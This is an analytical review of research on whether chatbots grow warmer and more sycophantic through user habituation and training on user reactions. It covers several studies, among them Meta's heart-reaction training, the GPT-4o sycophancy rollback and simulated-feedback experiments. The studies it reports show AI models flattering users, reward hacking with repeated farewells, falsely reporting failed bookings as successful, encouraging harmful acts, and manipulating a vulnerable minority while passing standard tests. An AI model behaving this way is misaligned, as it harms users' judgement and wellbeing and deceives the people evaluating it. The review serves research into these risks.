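Both trends fit the adaptation-level model, in which people respond to the gap between what they get and what they are used to. Someone used to ordinary chatbots will at first find a warm one pleasing and a cold one disappointing, and both reactions should shrink with time. For the advantage to fall from 11 points to 4 over 19 steps, the adaptation level would have to close about 5% of the gap at each session, a quarter of the 20% assumed in the earlier worked example. With users like these, an optimizer's reward would fall slowly, so it would gain little by escalating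 quickly.

The trial was too short to tell whether the advantage disappears. If it kept shrinking by 5% per session, it would still be about 1.4 points after another month. If it kept falling by the same number of points each session, people would by then prefer the cold chatbots by about 3 points.

The decline may reflect learning as well as habituation. A chatbot's claim that it has been thinking about your job interview may seem touching at first but hollow by the third week, once you have realized that it says such things to everyone. The falling ratings for feeling understood fit this explanation. The distinction matters for escalation because more warmth won't win back a user who has stopped believing in it. Researchers could separate the two by withholding the warm chatbot for a few weeks and then bringing it back. Habituation should at least partly wear off during the break, while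 disbelief should mostly remain.

### Emotional conversations lost their appeal too

The subject of conversation had a similar effect to the chatbot's warmth. In the first session, people who discussed emotional topics rated the chatbot 2.6 points more engaging than people who discussed politics did. This advantage shrank by 0.22 points per session, so it would have disappeared by about the thirteenth session, and over the whole month there was no significant difference. People also came to find emotional conversations less helpful, but warmth didn't have this effect.

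The appeal of emotional conversation faded even though participants could choose a new subject every day from a menu of 25 topics. This is weak evidence against the idea that variety keeps people from tiring, at least when only the topic varies and the chatbot's manner stays the same. Half of the chatbots could also refer to previous conversations, but this made no reliable difference to how much people liked them.

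### Why more warmth may not help

In the trial, the chatbot's appeal rose with warmth up to a moderate setting (λ = 0.5) and then dropped. Attachment to the chatbot and interest in having an AI companion in future followed a similar pattern. These results conflict with the basic adaptation-level model, in which people always welcome more intensity.

Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel at robots that look almost human. A chatbot that claims a childhood or shows strong emotion may put people off because they know it is a machine. Poor writing is a less likely reason, because the preliminary study found little loss of coherence at the strongest setting.

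The trial supports one premise of the argument for escalation, that people get used to warmth, but it undermines another, because past a moderate level more warmth makes a chatbot less appealing. A company that started with a cold chatbot and ran a series of A/B tests would probably raise the warmth to about 0.5 and stop. Ratings would then slip by a few points as users got used to the new level, but tests of a still warmer version would fail.

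The result depends on which behaviours increase. The steering vector raises jokes, claims of feeling, self-disclosure and several other behaviours together. People may dislike claims of lived experience at high doses and still welcome stronger compliments. A system that can adjust each behaviour separately might find one it can keep increasing without putting people off.

### Sadder to leave, but less keen on the conversations

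People may come to like a chatbot less without wanting it less. At the end of each week, Kirk and colleagues asked participants to rate how sad they felt that the week's conversations were over, and treated this "separation distress" as a sign of wanting. It rose by about 2 points a week on average, and faster with warmer chatbots. Most of the rise came in the final week, when people were about to lose access altogether. Some of the sadness may have been about the end of an enjoyable, paid study, but that wouldn't explain why it was greater with warm chatbots.

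People who had used the warm chatbots also expressed more interest in seeking AI companionship in future, by 5.8 points out of 100. After the last session, participants could finish immediately or spend extra, unpaid time saying goodbye to their chatbot, and 44% chose to say goodbye.

For comparison, Kirk and colleagues ran a separate study in which 1,506 people talked to the chatbot for a single session. People in the four-week trial had about twice the odds of saying goodbye, and that was the only study in which warmth affected whether people said it. But the researchers didn't assign people to the two studies at random, so those willing to talk to a chatbot every weekday for a month may have been more sociable towards it from the start.

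The researchers also sorted participants by whether their liking and their separation distress rose or fell over the month. Both rose for 45% of people and both fell for 18%. Another 14% liked the chatbot more and felt less distress. The remaining 23% showed the worrying combination of more distress and less liking.

The 23% figure covers everyone in the trial, including people with cold chatbots, and the main classification used only the direction of each change, however small. Liking fell for about 41% of participants and distress rose for about 68%. If these changes were unrelated, about 28% of people would show both, so the worrying combination was somewhat less common than expected by chance.

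The comparison between settings is better evidence. For every 23 people who used a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, about one more person showed the combination. Among people who discussed emotional topics with warm chatbots, one more in every 11 showed it than among people who discussed politics with cold ones.

Because the two measures diverge, an optimizer's behavior depends heavily on which one is used as its score. Ratings given after each conversation fall slightly over the month, so a system optimized for them has a weak incentive to try something new. If the score is whether people return, a moderately warm chatbot could keep doing well without changing.

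However, people who report attachment to a chatbot in a survey may not go on to use it much. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared people who talked to a companion chatbot with people who played word games. Of the 65 people in each group who answered a follow-up survey four weeks after the study ended, 14 had kept using the chatbot and 40 had kept playing word games. The sample is small, and word games may be easier to fit into a day, but the result is some evidence against the idea that companion chatbots are unusually hard to stop using.

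Kirk and colleagues paid participants in their trial £12 an hour, plus bonuses for finishing each week, so anyone who left out of boredom gave up money. They also set the timing and length of the conversations. Outside the trial, users can delete a chatbot after two days, or talk to it for three hours in one night, which gives them little time to recover between compliments. The trial tested only one model, much smaller than the most capable ones.

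### What people prefer after one conversation

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with, validate or praise the user beyond what the facts warrant. It overlaps with warmth, but a chatbot can have either without the other. The steering vector increased both. Across a range slightly wider than the one in the trial, the model's average score on sycophancy tests rose from 37% to 89%. We therefore can't tell whether Kirk's participants got tired of the chatbot's personality, its agreement, or both.

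In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of agreement more directly in three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two experiments, 1,605 participants imagined themselves in a dispute adapted from a Reddit forum, where users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds.

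People rated the reply that took their side 9 to 15% higher in quality across the experiments. After the live conversations, they were 13% more willing to use the same chatbot again for similar questions, a difference of about 0.6 on a seven-point scale. They also trusted it more, both as a capable adviser and as a moral one.

A single live conversation with a sycophantic chatbot harmed participants' judgement, though, even without any escalation. Afterwards, they felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship.

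A friendlier tone mattered much less than agreement. One of the experiments varied whether the reply sounded like a close friend or a machine, and this did not significantly affect the reply's perceived quality or participants' willingness to return.

Cheng and colleagues had no neutral chatbot for comparison. Neutral replies were hard to include because participants often took them as approval. According to an earlier preprint under the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), they told one version of the chatbot to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat it as unreasonable and unacceptable. Some of participants' apparent preference for flattery may therefore be a dislike of being condemned.

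The experiments measure about the same thing as the first session of the Kirk trial, and in both, people responded better in the moment to the more pleasing chatbot. The trial's later sessions suggest that first reactions overstate how engaging people will find a warm chatbot after a month. Researchers had to test agreement over repeated sessions to find out whether its appeal fades in the same way.

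### Three weeks of agreement

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week experiment with 1,364 US adults. Some talked to a sycophantic chatbot, others to a neutral or a challenging one, and a control group used none. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal decisions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The topics deliberately involved questionable choices, so that agreement could be harmful. All three chatbots used GPT-4o with the same instructions on tone, so the experiment isolated the effect of agreement better than the Kirk trial did.

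From the start, people who used the sycophantic chatbot felt more understood than those who used the neutral one, and the difference grew even though the chatbot forgot each conversation as soon as it ended. Other ratings, such as how good people felt afterwards, stayed flat or fell slightly. Throughout the three weeks, participants still found the sycophantic chatbot more helpful than the alternatives and felt better after using it.

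These results are hard to reconcile with a strong version of the habituation argument. If people quickly tired of hearing that they were right, the sycophantic chatbot should have lost its lead. Instead, one of the responses grew stronger with repetition, as in the mere exposure effect or preference amplification. Scoring a system on that response would reward sycophancy, but there would be no fading reaction to push the system to become more sycophantic every week.

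In the Kirk trial, by contrast, feeling understood declined over the month. The measures differ, since Kirk and colleagues combined it with feeling connected and asked once a week, while Ibrahim and colleagues asked after every conversation. What the chatbot says probably matters as well. A made-up personality has a limited stock of anecdotes and jokes, which may soon sound familiar. A chatbot that agrees with the user is responding to their latest problem, so "you were right to leave early" and "you were right to turn down the loan" may feel like separate support. If so, people could tire far more slowly of flattery tied to the details of their lives than of "what a sharp question".

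Ibrahim and colleagues also found that participants with the sycophantic chatbot reported less satisfaction with their real social interactions than those with the neutral one (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they didn't spend less time with other people. We would expect this if the chatbot's steady agreement had raised their adaptation level, so that ordinary conversation felt less supportive. The result also resembles Davis and Wagner's finding that animals used to strong tones reacted less to a moderate one. But the difference is small, and participants didn't report feeling significantly less understood by other people.

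In a separate experiment, 500 people had short conversations with all three kinds of chatbot and chose one to continue with. The sycophantic one got 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it said that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Cheng's experiments had no neutral chatbot, and this experiment partly makes up for that.

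### Older and longer studies of companion chatbots

Researchers saw the appeal of social chatbots fade before today's assistants existed. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* describes a 2021 study by Croes and Antheunis in which 118 people talked to a chatbot seven times over three weeks. Their attraction to it fell over the course of the study. They may have grown used to its friendly manner, or they may have noticed how little an older chatbot could do.

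A more recent study, *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), points the other way. People who already had AI companions talked to an unfamiliar chatbot once a week for a month. By the third week, they saw it more as they saw their own companions, which suggests growing familiarity rather than boredom. But any habituation may have worn off between the weekly conversations, and people who already use AI companions may tire of chatbots more slowly than most.

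The same kind of selection affects studies of existing users. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed up 439 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters. Overall, engagement persisted, and the most intensive initial users were the most likely to continue. But 108 users, about a quarter, had stopped. Some of them may have become bored, and those who stayed may be people who tire slowly or not at all.

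A company that looks only at its current users would have trouble detecting habituation, because the people who habituate most can leave. Its average ratings could hold steady or even rise while many individuals were losing interest. The Kirk trial largely avoids this problem because few participants dropped out.

### Does the preferred dose rise?

Even if people clearly respond less to a chatbot's warmth over time, we can't infer from that what they would like instead. If the level of warmth they find most appealing rises as they get used to a warm chatbot, a system scored on their reactions would have to keep getting warmer to satisfy them. If that level stays the same, the system can stay there despite the slight loss of appeal, or look for variety. If it falls, the system would do better by becoming more reserved.

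The Kirk trial seems at first to favour the last possibility. A simplified version of its analysis, with invented numbers, shows why. Suppose that appeal in the first week is

appeal = 8λ − 8λ²

This is highest at λ = 0.5. If exposure reduces the benefit of warmth and the first 8 becomes a 4, the peak moves down to 0.25. Kirk and colleagues found that the benefit of warmth shrank with time, so their equation implies that the peak moves down too.

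But the equation made this result almost inevitable. It lets appeal curve with warmth but requires the change over time to be linear in warmth, so each extra unit of warmth adds or subtracts the same amount of appeal per session. If warm chatbots lose appeal relative to less warm ones, the peak in appeal must therefore shift to a lower level of warmth, whether or not moderate and extreme warmth really fade at different speeds.

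A more basic problem is that each participant kept one setting throughout. The week-four curve compares people used to 0.5 with other people used to 1, each judging the only chatbot they had. It doesn't show whether someone who had spent a month at 0.5 would now enjoy 1. In the adaptation-level model, the curve would flatten as people got used to their own settings, yet each of them could still welcome a warmer chatbot.

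Kirk and colleagues say that excessive warmth backfires especially over longer periods. If people had disliked the strongest setting only because it was such a jump from what they knew, they should have come to like it more over the weeks, as others did with the cold chatbots. This is indirect evidence against the idea that people prefer more warmth as they gain experience, although an analysis that models change over time as a straight line can't give precise evidence about one setting.

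None of these studies varied how warm or flattering the chatbot was for the same person over weeks of use, and no published trial appears to have done so. The closest are the preliminary study by Kirk and colleagues and the choice experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues. Both let people compare several versions of a chatbot, but in one sitting, before they could get used to any of them.

A trial could repeat that comparison at the beginning and end of a month, with some people using a warm chatbot in between and others a cold one. If the preferred dose rose only in the first group, the evidence for escalation would be much stronger. People would need to use the new setting for more than a day or two, because change can be attractive in itself. According to the gain-loss theory of attraction in social psychology, people respond more to someone who becomes friendlier than to someone who was friendly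 all along. Users might respond the same way for a while to a chatbot that had just become warmer, even if their preferred dose hadn't changed.

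## Does training push chatbots toward more warmth and flattery?

When users tap a heart under a chatbot's reply, they give the company data for training the chatbot's next version. The company can use these reactions to build a reward model, which predicts how much people will approve of a reply. During training, the chatbot writes several replies to the same message, the reward model scores each one, and the chatbot becomes more likely to write replies like those that scored well. Companies need a reward model because training requires a score for every reply and real reactions are scarce. For example, users of Meta's chatbot put a heart on only about one reply in a thousand.

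Developers have traditionally built reward models from the judgements of paid annotators, who compare replies using written guidelines. Users have no guidelines and react to whatever pleases them at the time, so a score based on their reactions is much closer to a measure of momentary satisfaction. If users give more heart reactions to warm and flattering replies, training on those reactions should make the chatbot warmer and more flattering. There is good evidence that this happens, but much less evidence that the warmth would keep rising.

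### Meta's heart-reaction experiment

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes training Meta's chatbot on heart reactions and testing the result on the public. The researchers chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them tended to stay. Users whose share of hearts on the first day was ten percentage points higher had 8% better odds of still being active in the second week, compared with 5% better odds for the same difference in thumbs-up ratings. These are only correlations, and people who like a chatbot immediately are probably more likely both to give hearts and to come back.

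The reward model was trained on a million replies, a tenth of which had received a heart. Its input for each reply included at most ten turns of the conversation. It became good at recognizing an encouraging tone but remained poor at distinguishing accurate replies from inaccurate ones.

Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a chatbot based on Llama 3. In all three, helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3, both scored by reward models built on annotators' judgements. The weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. The researchers randomly assigned real users to the versions and collected at least a million prompts for each.

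| Weight on hearts | Hearts per million replies | Change in heart rate | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 1,000 | – | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | About 1,097 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | About 1,280 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

The smaller increase is quite uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 19%. The interval for the larger increase is about 19% to 37%. Both intervals may be too narrow because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, even though one enthusiastic user can give many hearts.

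The most visible change was a more cheerful tone, with more exclamation marks. When a user expressed gratitude, the version not trained on hearts wished them a wonderful rest of the day, while a version trained on hearts wished them "a blessed day filled with joy, love, and positivity". Replies stayed about the same length. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat, where tone probably matters more than in a request for a recipe.

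Helpfulness fell as the weight on hearts rose. The scores in the table have no natural unit, but Han and colleagues trained their reward model with the standard method, which relates score differences to annotators' preferences. If two replies' scores differ by d, annotators should prefer the higher-scoring one with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e^−d). The gap between the first and last versions is 0.25, so annotators should prefer the first version's reply roughly 56% of the time. Unsafe replies to a set of test prompts rose slightly, from 11.4% to just under 13% in both versions trained on hearts.

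The farewells are an example of reward hacking, in which a system raises its score without providing what the score is supposed to measure. Users often give a heart as they leave, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have received one. The version with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye repeatedly when a user typed gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without them. Rewarding a system for reactions therefore doesn't necessarily lead it to prolong conversations. We would expect it to prolong them if Meta had rewarded time spent chatting instead.

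This is strong evidence that training on momentary reactions makes a chatbot's tone warmer. However, it shows a single rise for each weight, because Han and colleagues trained each version once and compared the three with different users. They report one average for each version rather than a daily trend, so part of the increase could be a novelty effect. One reason to suspect this is that the advantage of warm chatbots shrank over a month in the trial by Kirk and colleagues.

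### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version was more emotionally intense than the one it replaced. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. Later that week, OpenAI gave more detail in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The GPT‑4o update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and had also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. OpenAI believes these changes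 together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the launch, most of OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its launch process, so it trusted the users' reactions and launched the update. After two days of wider use, the company concluded that this had been a mistake.

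OpenAI didn't isolate the effect of thumbs-up ratings in this episode. It said that each change looked beneficial individually and that the ratings had "likely" amplified the shift. Meta's experiment is better evidence of how such feedback affects a chatbot because only the weight on hearts differed between versions.

The timing also makes habituation an unlikely explanation, because sycophancy jumped with one update and most users had the new version for only a few days. OpenAI's remark about interactions changing over time might mean that people tire of flattery, or only that flattery does harm that quick ratings miss. The company published no data on whether users had stopped responding to the earlier, milder version. Without such data, the update looks like a one-time increase in sycophancy that went too far.

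### Simulated users and simulated audiences

Before either of these events, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had studied the same kind of training in simulations. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, they trained small language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by another language model. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they badly wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rated it well if it supported them. In another, users asked for a booking and couldn't see that the booking tool had failed.

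Within a few rounds of training, the therapy chatbot learned to encourage drug use and violence, and the booking assistant learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded, even though both had started out with safety training. Their behaviour became more extreme with each round. The change was gradual because the chatbots could only build on whatever slightly better-rated replies they happened to produce, and training stopped once the ratings levelled off. This pattern resembles escalation, but the simulated users never got used to anything, so a gradual increase during training can be a one-time rise spread over many steps.

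Williams and colleagues also tried a more realistic mixture of users. Even when only 2% of them would reward harmful encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognize these users from cues about their character and encourage them, while behaving properly with everyone else. Its scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity hardly changed.

Attempts to prevent this had mixed results. Williams and colleagues added safety data, up to three-quarters of the training material, with little effect on the therapy chatbot. They also used another model to remove harmful conversations before training. This stopped the booking assistant from lying, but it then learned to talk people out of booking.

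The simulated users were designed to reward bad advice, so the experiments show what a chatbot can learn from such users, not how common those users are. Meta's later experiment used real people, and Han and colleagues described a bubblier chatbot that said goodbye too often, not one that encouraged drug use. Meta's training included separate rewards for safety and helpfulness, which may have helped prevent more harmful behavior. But an average over a million prompts could easily hide the fact that a chatbot treats 2% of its users very differently.

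*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) also used a simulation, but with an audience instead of individual users. Two small models, Qwen and Llama, wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each task, a model wrote two versions, 20 simulated people chose between them, and the researchers trained the model on the winner. The table shows results for the more successful variant of the method, in which they also trained the model to predict the audience's reasons. Each model's opponent is the same model before training, so 50% would mean no improvement.

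| Model and task | Contests won after training | Problem measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, sales | 55.9% | Misrepresenting the product | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Llama, elections | 54.9% | Populist rhetoric | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Llama, elections | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Qwen, social media | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Llama, social media | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

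Across both models, the problems that El and Zou measured got worse in nine out of ten comparisons. The exception was Llama's social media posts, which won more contests and contained less disinformation. Some of the paper's headline figures pair results from different models. For example, it reports a 4.9% gain in vote share alongside a 22.3% rise in disinformation, but the first figure is for Llama and the second is for Qwen.

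The increase in populist rhetoric is the most relevant result for drama and emotional intensity. In one example, a candidate began as a "defender of our Constitution" and ended up standing against the "radical progressive left's assault" on it. El and Zou also tested the sales pitches on real people, who preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons. They didn't do this for campaign statements or posts, so we don't know whether real voters would have preferred the angrier version.

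Like the simulated users, the audience had no memory of earlier messages and couldn't tire of them. Competition could still keep intensity rising, though this study didn't test that. If two candidates retrain against each other's latest statements, each needs to be a little more striking than the other, even if voters react to each level of anger as strongly as ever. This would look like escalation, but the pressure would come from the rival rather than from habituation.

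### The rise across 100 models

If training pushes chatbots toward warmth, newer models should be warmer on average than older ones. Kirk and colleagues gave the same 100 prompts to 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and had GPT-4.1 rate each reply for relationship-seeking on a ten-point scale. The average rating rose by 0.95 points a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.69 to 1.21.

This is quite a fast rise, but its cause is unclear. Developers may have trained on users' reactions, deliberately designed friendlier personalities or copied a successful competitor. The test also used only one reply to each prompt, so it shows how a chatbot treats a stranger, not someone it has talked to for months.

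The level of warmth that models had reached by 2025 is more informative than how fast it rose. Kirk and colleagues matched the ratings to the settings in their trial, where people found chatbots most appealing at a warmth of λ = 0.5. The median model released in 2025 corresponded to λ = 0.28, which is still below the level people liked best, as we would expect partway through a one-time rise.

If developers are simply approaching the level that users prefer, about λ = 0.5, a rough calculation suggests that the rise should flatten around early 2026. In the validation tests, one unit of λ was worth about 2.4 points on a ten-point scale, so a rise of 0.95 points a year is about 0.4 units of λ. At that rate, the median model would go from 0.28 to 0.5 in a little over six months. The two scales came from different sets of prompts and different graders, so the date could easily be wrong by a year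 or so. A trend that continued well past 0.5 would need another explanation, such as users getting used to warmth and wanting more.

Records of real use show a similar rise over the same years. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) analysed ChatGPT histories donated by 300 people, covering January 2023 to October 2025. ChatGPT presented itself in human-like ways in about 30% of its messages until mid-2024 and in around 60% by the end of that period. Users addressed ChatGPT in human-like ways in 20 to 30% of turns throughout, so Karnam and colleagues attribute the change to the model rather than its users.

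Their measure is broader than warmth, however. About two-thirds of the human-like messages made what they call personhood claims, which can be as slight as using the word "I". More than a third expressed an internal state, such as being glad, and only 9% showed relationship-building, such as sympathy for the user's situation. The figures also count how many messages had any of these features, not how strong the features were. A chatbot that said "I'm glad" in more of its messages would score higher without any message becoming warmer.

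Karnam and colleagues also found that the share of conversations in which ChatGPT's users accepted at least one of its suggestions for continuing rose from about 11% to almost 50%. By contrast, Meta's chatbot asked fewer follow-up questions when trained on hearts. Training that makes chatbots warmer can therefore have opposite effects on their other habits, depending on what companies reward. OpenAI hasn't published enough about its reward signals for outsiders to tell which, if any, led to ChatGPT's follow-up questions.

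### Escalation from one release to the next

Habituation isn't needed to explain any of this evidence, but training could still produce escalation in two ways. In the first, the developer tunes each new release on the reactions of people who have got used to the previous one.

Suppose a chatbot's replies range in warmth from 3 to 5, with an average of 4, and users give hearts to replies that are warmer than they are used to. The reward model learns that replies at 5 get hearts and replies at 4 don't, so the next release averages 5. After a few months, users are used to 5 and give hearts to replies at 6 instead. If the company trains a new reward model on new reactions, the following release averages 6.

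The process resembles the ratchet of A/B tests in the adaptation-level model, except that the company doesn't need to try a warmer version on purpose. Warmth keeps rising only if users keep wanting more of it. If every user had a fixed favourite level of 6, the first three releases would be the same as if users kept wanting more, but the rise would then stop.

Releases can come often enough for this. OpenAI said in May 2025 that it had made five major updates to GPT-4o since launching it a year earlier, or about one every ten weeks. In the Kirk trial, the advantage of warm chatbots shrank by about 5% per session. If that decline was entirely due to users adapting, someone who talks to a chatbot every weekday would adapt more than 90% of the way to a new level of warmth before the next update.

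Some of a release's warmth can also pass directly to the next one. OpenAI says that it starts with a pre-trained base model, which hasn't yet learned from users' reactions, and first trains it on ideal replies written by humans or existing models. If the existing models are already effusive, the new one becomes more effusive before it receives any ratings.

Han and colleagues used Meta's reward model to predict how ten past updates had changed the heart rate in A/B tests, and the predictions had a 0.95 correlation with the results. This doesn't show that users' tastes stay fixed between releases. Both groups in an A/B test come from the same population and are used to about the same level. In the adaptation-level model, that level cancels when we subtract one group's first response from the other's, so the reward model could predict every test correctly even while users were getting used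 to each new release.

To find this kind of escalation, researchers would have to see the rate of heart reactions fall back after each release and the next release become warmer as a result. No developer has published such data. In the Kirk trial, people found moderately warm chatbots most appealing, which is the main reason to doubt that escalation would go far. It would stop at that level unless people came to prefer more warmth as they got used to warmer chatbots.

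### Escalation within one user's history

The other possibility is that a chatbot becomes warmer with a particular user as that user's reactions fade. This could happen within a single release, without retraining, because the chatbot would treat new and long-standing users differently.

Meta's system couldn't have learned to do this over weeks. Its reward model received at most ten turns of conversation, so it couldn't distinguish a user who had received one compliment that month from one who had received three hundred. It doesn't seem to have learned much about repetition even within those ten turns, judging by the chatbot that kept saying goodbye, although Han and colleagues give only a couple of examples.

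Longer memory would change the information available to the system, while a reward for retention, meaning whether users come back, would change what it is optimized for.

| | Reward for each reaction | Reward for returning weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Ten turns of history | A manner that suits the current conversation | A manner that brings most people back |
| Months of history | More warmth, or a change, for users who have stopped reacting | A schedule for each user, with rises, variety or rest |

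If a chatbot has a long memory and is rewarded for each user reaction, its reward model could learn any tendency of heavily praised users to respond only to stronger praise, much as a recommender could learn a similar pattern with videos. The chatbot would give stronger praise only after the reaction had faded, because saving a compliment for later earns no reward.

Adding a reward for retention would favour chatbots that plan ahead. A chatbot could increase its warmth slowly, as in the adaptation-level model with diminishing returns, and hold back its warmest replies in the first week. But if flattery regains its effect after a break, the same reward would favour leaving it out for a few days. A retention reward therefore doesn't necessarily lead to escalation. It could still be harmful, because people may return to a chatbot they no longer enjoy much.

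Such a schedule would also be hard to learn. A month of use produces data on hundreds of replies but only one data point on whether the user came back, so it is difficult to tell which replies made the difference. Han and colleagues warn that very long-term signals such as retention can be hard to model, though retention is among the signals they would like to explore. When Williams and colleagues tried optimizing over up to ten steps, training became unstable and produced only slightly more harmful behaviour than training over one or two steps. They expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for optimizing over longer horizons improve.

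Some evidence supports parts of this route. The simulated therapy chatbot treated users differently according to their character, which shows that training can tailor behaviour to the individual. But each of its conversations was a single exchange, so it couldn't adapt as a person changed. OpenAI has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general increase. Memory made no reliable difference to liking in the Kirk trial, but nobody had trained that chatbot to exploit what it remembered.

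The test of 100 models would not detect a chatbot that escalated with individual users. Every prompt in the test came from a user with no history, so a chatbot that gave its most intense replies only to users who had stopped reacting to milder ones would appear quite moderate.

### Reported reductions since 2025

Since the GPT-4o episode, developers have tried to make their chatbots less sycophantic. Hindustan Times' *The three chatbot behaviors that can drive humans to delusional thinking* collects several of their claims. OpenAI said sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% to under 6% with GPT-5, and it has discontinued GPT-4o. Anthropic said Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 when people asked for relationship advice, and that Opus 4.8 improved further. Google said it had trained Gemini not to reinforce false beliefs.

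If these figures are right, sycophancy doesn't inevitably rise with each release. Developers can push against what users reward, as OpenAI began to do when it added tests for sycophancy to its launch process. But the incentive remains. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association told the newspaper that removing other features that make chatbots compelling, such as follow-up questions, would go against the companies' business model.

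The claims come from the companies themselves, and we can't combine them into a trend because each company used its own test. Williams and colleagues' results are another reason for caution, since their chatbots passed standard sycophancy tests while manipulating a small group of users. Less sycophancy also doesn't have to mean less warmth, since a chatbot can affectionately tell someone that their business plan is bad.

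Independent measurements from 2026 are mixed. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) compares eight models with human supporters in conversations where people disclose personal matters to different degrees. All eight models agreed with the user more than the human supporters did, but one of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, scored below the humans on anthropomorphism, or presenting itself as a person. That model's results are hard to reconcile with a general rise in every trait that users find warm.

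*CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney et al., 2026) tested eight models from four companies with a simulated user who grows attached to the chatbot, and measured how much each model encouraged the attachment. Models from the same company behaved much more alike than models from different companies, which suggests each company's training choices matter more than model size. Two language models graded the replies and often disagreed about the size of an effect, but they ranked the eight chatbots in the same order.

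The comparison also gives slight evidence about escalation between releases. Google's two models were older and newer versions of Gemini Flash, and xAI's two were older and newer versions of a fast Grok model. If each release were much warmer than the last, the models in each pair should have differed a lot, but differences within companies were small. Two pairs are very few, though, and a small increase with every release could still add up over several years.

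No one appears to have repeated the 100-model test on models released in 2026, so it is unclear whether average warmth has levelled off near the amount people liked best. Finding out would take little more than the original 100 prompts, the same grader and the new models.

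## Does emotional intensity rise within long conversations?

A conversation with a chatbot can begin with a complaint about work and reach declarations of love several hundred messages later. Emotional intensity can rise within a conversation for three different reasons, even though the change looks like escalation in a transcript.

Emotional intensity may rise within a long conversation because the chatbot is continuing its own tone. A language model writes each reply as a continuation of the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies, so one affectionate message makes another more likely. The chatbot may also be following the user, who writes "I feel so close to you tonight" and gets a reply in kind. Or it may be raising the intensity because the user has stopped reacting to milder replies. Only the last process is escalation, since the first two would produce the same rise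 even if the user never got used to milder replies.

The timing should differ too. A chatbot that follows the user's intensity should become more intense just after the user does, while one that escalates should do so when the user's reactions have weakened. Whether people tire of warmth within a single conversation is uncertain, because the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues collected ratings only after each conversation ended.

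### Chat logs from people who came to harm

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages between chatbots and 19 people who reported psychological harm from using them. All 19 logs contained signs of delusional thinking, such as a belief that the chatbot was conscious or that the user had discovered faster-than-light travel. One user died by suicide. Where the researchers could identify the chatbot, it was usually GPT-4o.

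The researchers read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes for what a message might contain. They gave each message, along with the three before it, to Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which rated how well each code fitted, from 0 to 10. A score of at least 7 counted as a match for most codes, and at least 9 for the rest. The model agreed with the majority of three human raters on 78% of 560 test judgements.

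More than 70% of the chatbots' messages matched at least one code for sycophancy, though the paper's introduction gives the figure as more than 80%. These codes cover more than undeserved praise and agreement. The most common one, which matched 65% of messages, covered any encouragement, even correctly telling users they were on the right track. Another covered summaries of what the user had said. A third covered claims that the user or their ideas had historic or cosmic importance, and matched 37.5% of messages. That figure may be much too high, since human raters confirmed only 4 of the 13 matches they checked. For the code covering romantic interest from the chatbot, they confirmed 11 of 12.

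Moore and colleagues report that after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it within the next three messages. This has to be a ratio of odds, as one of the paper's captions indicates, and not of probabilities. About 21.5% of the chatbots' messages were romantic, and by the researchers' method the usual chance of finding at least one in three messages is

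1 − (1 − 0.215)³ = 52%

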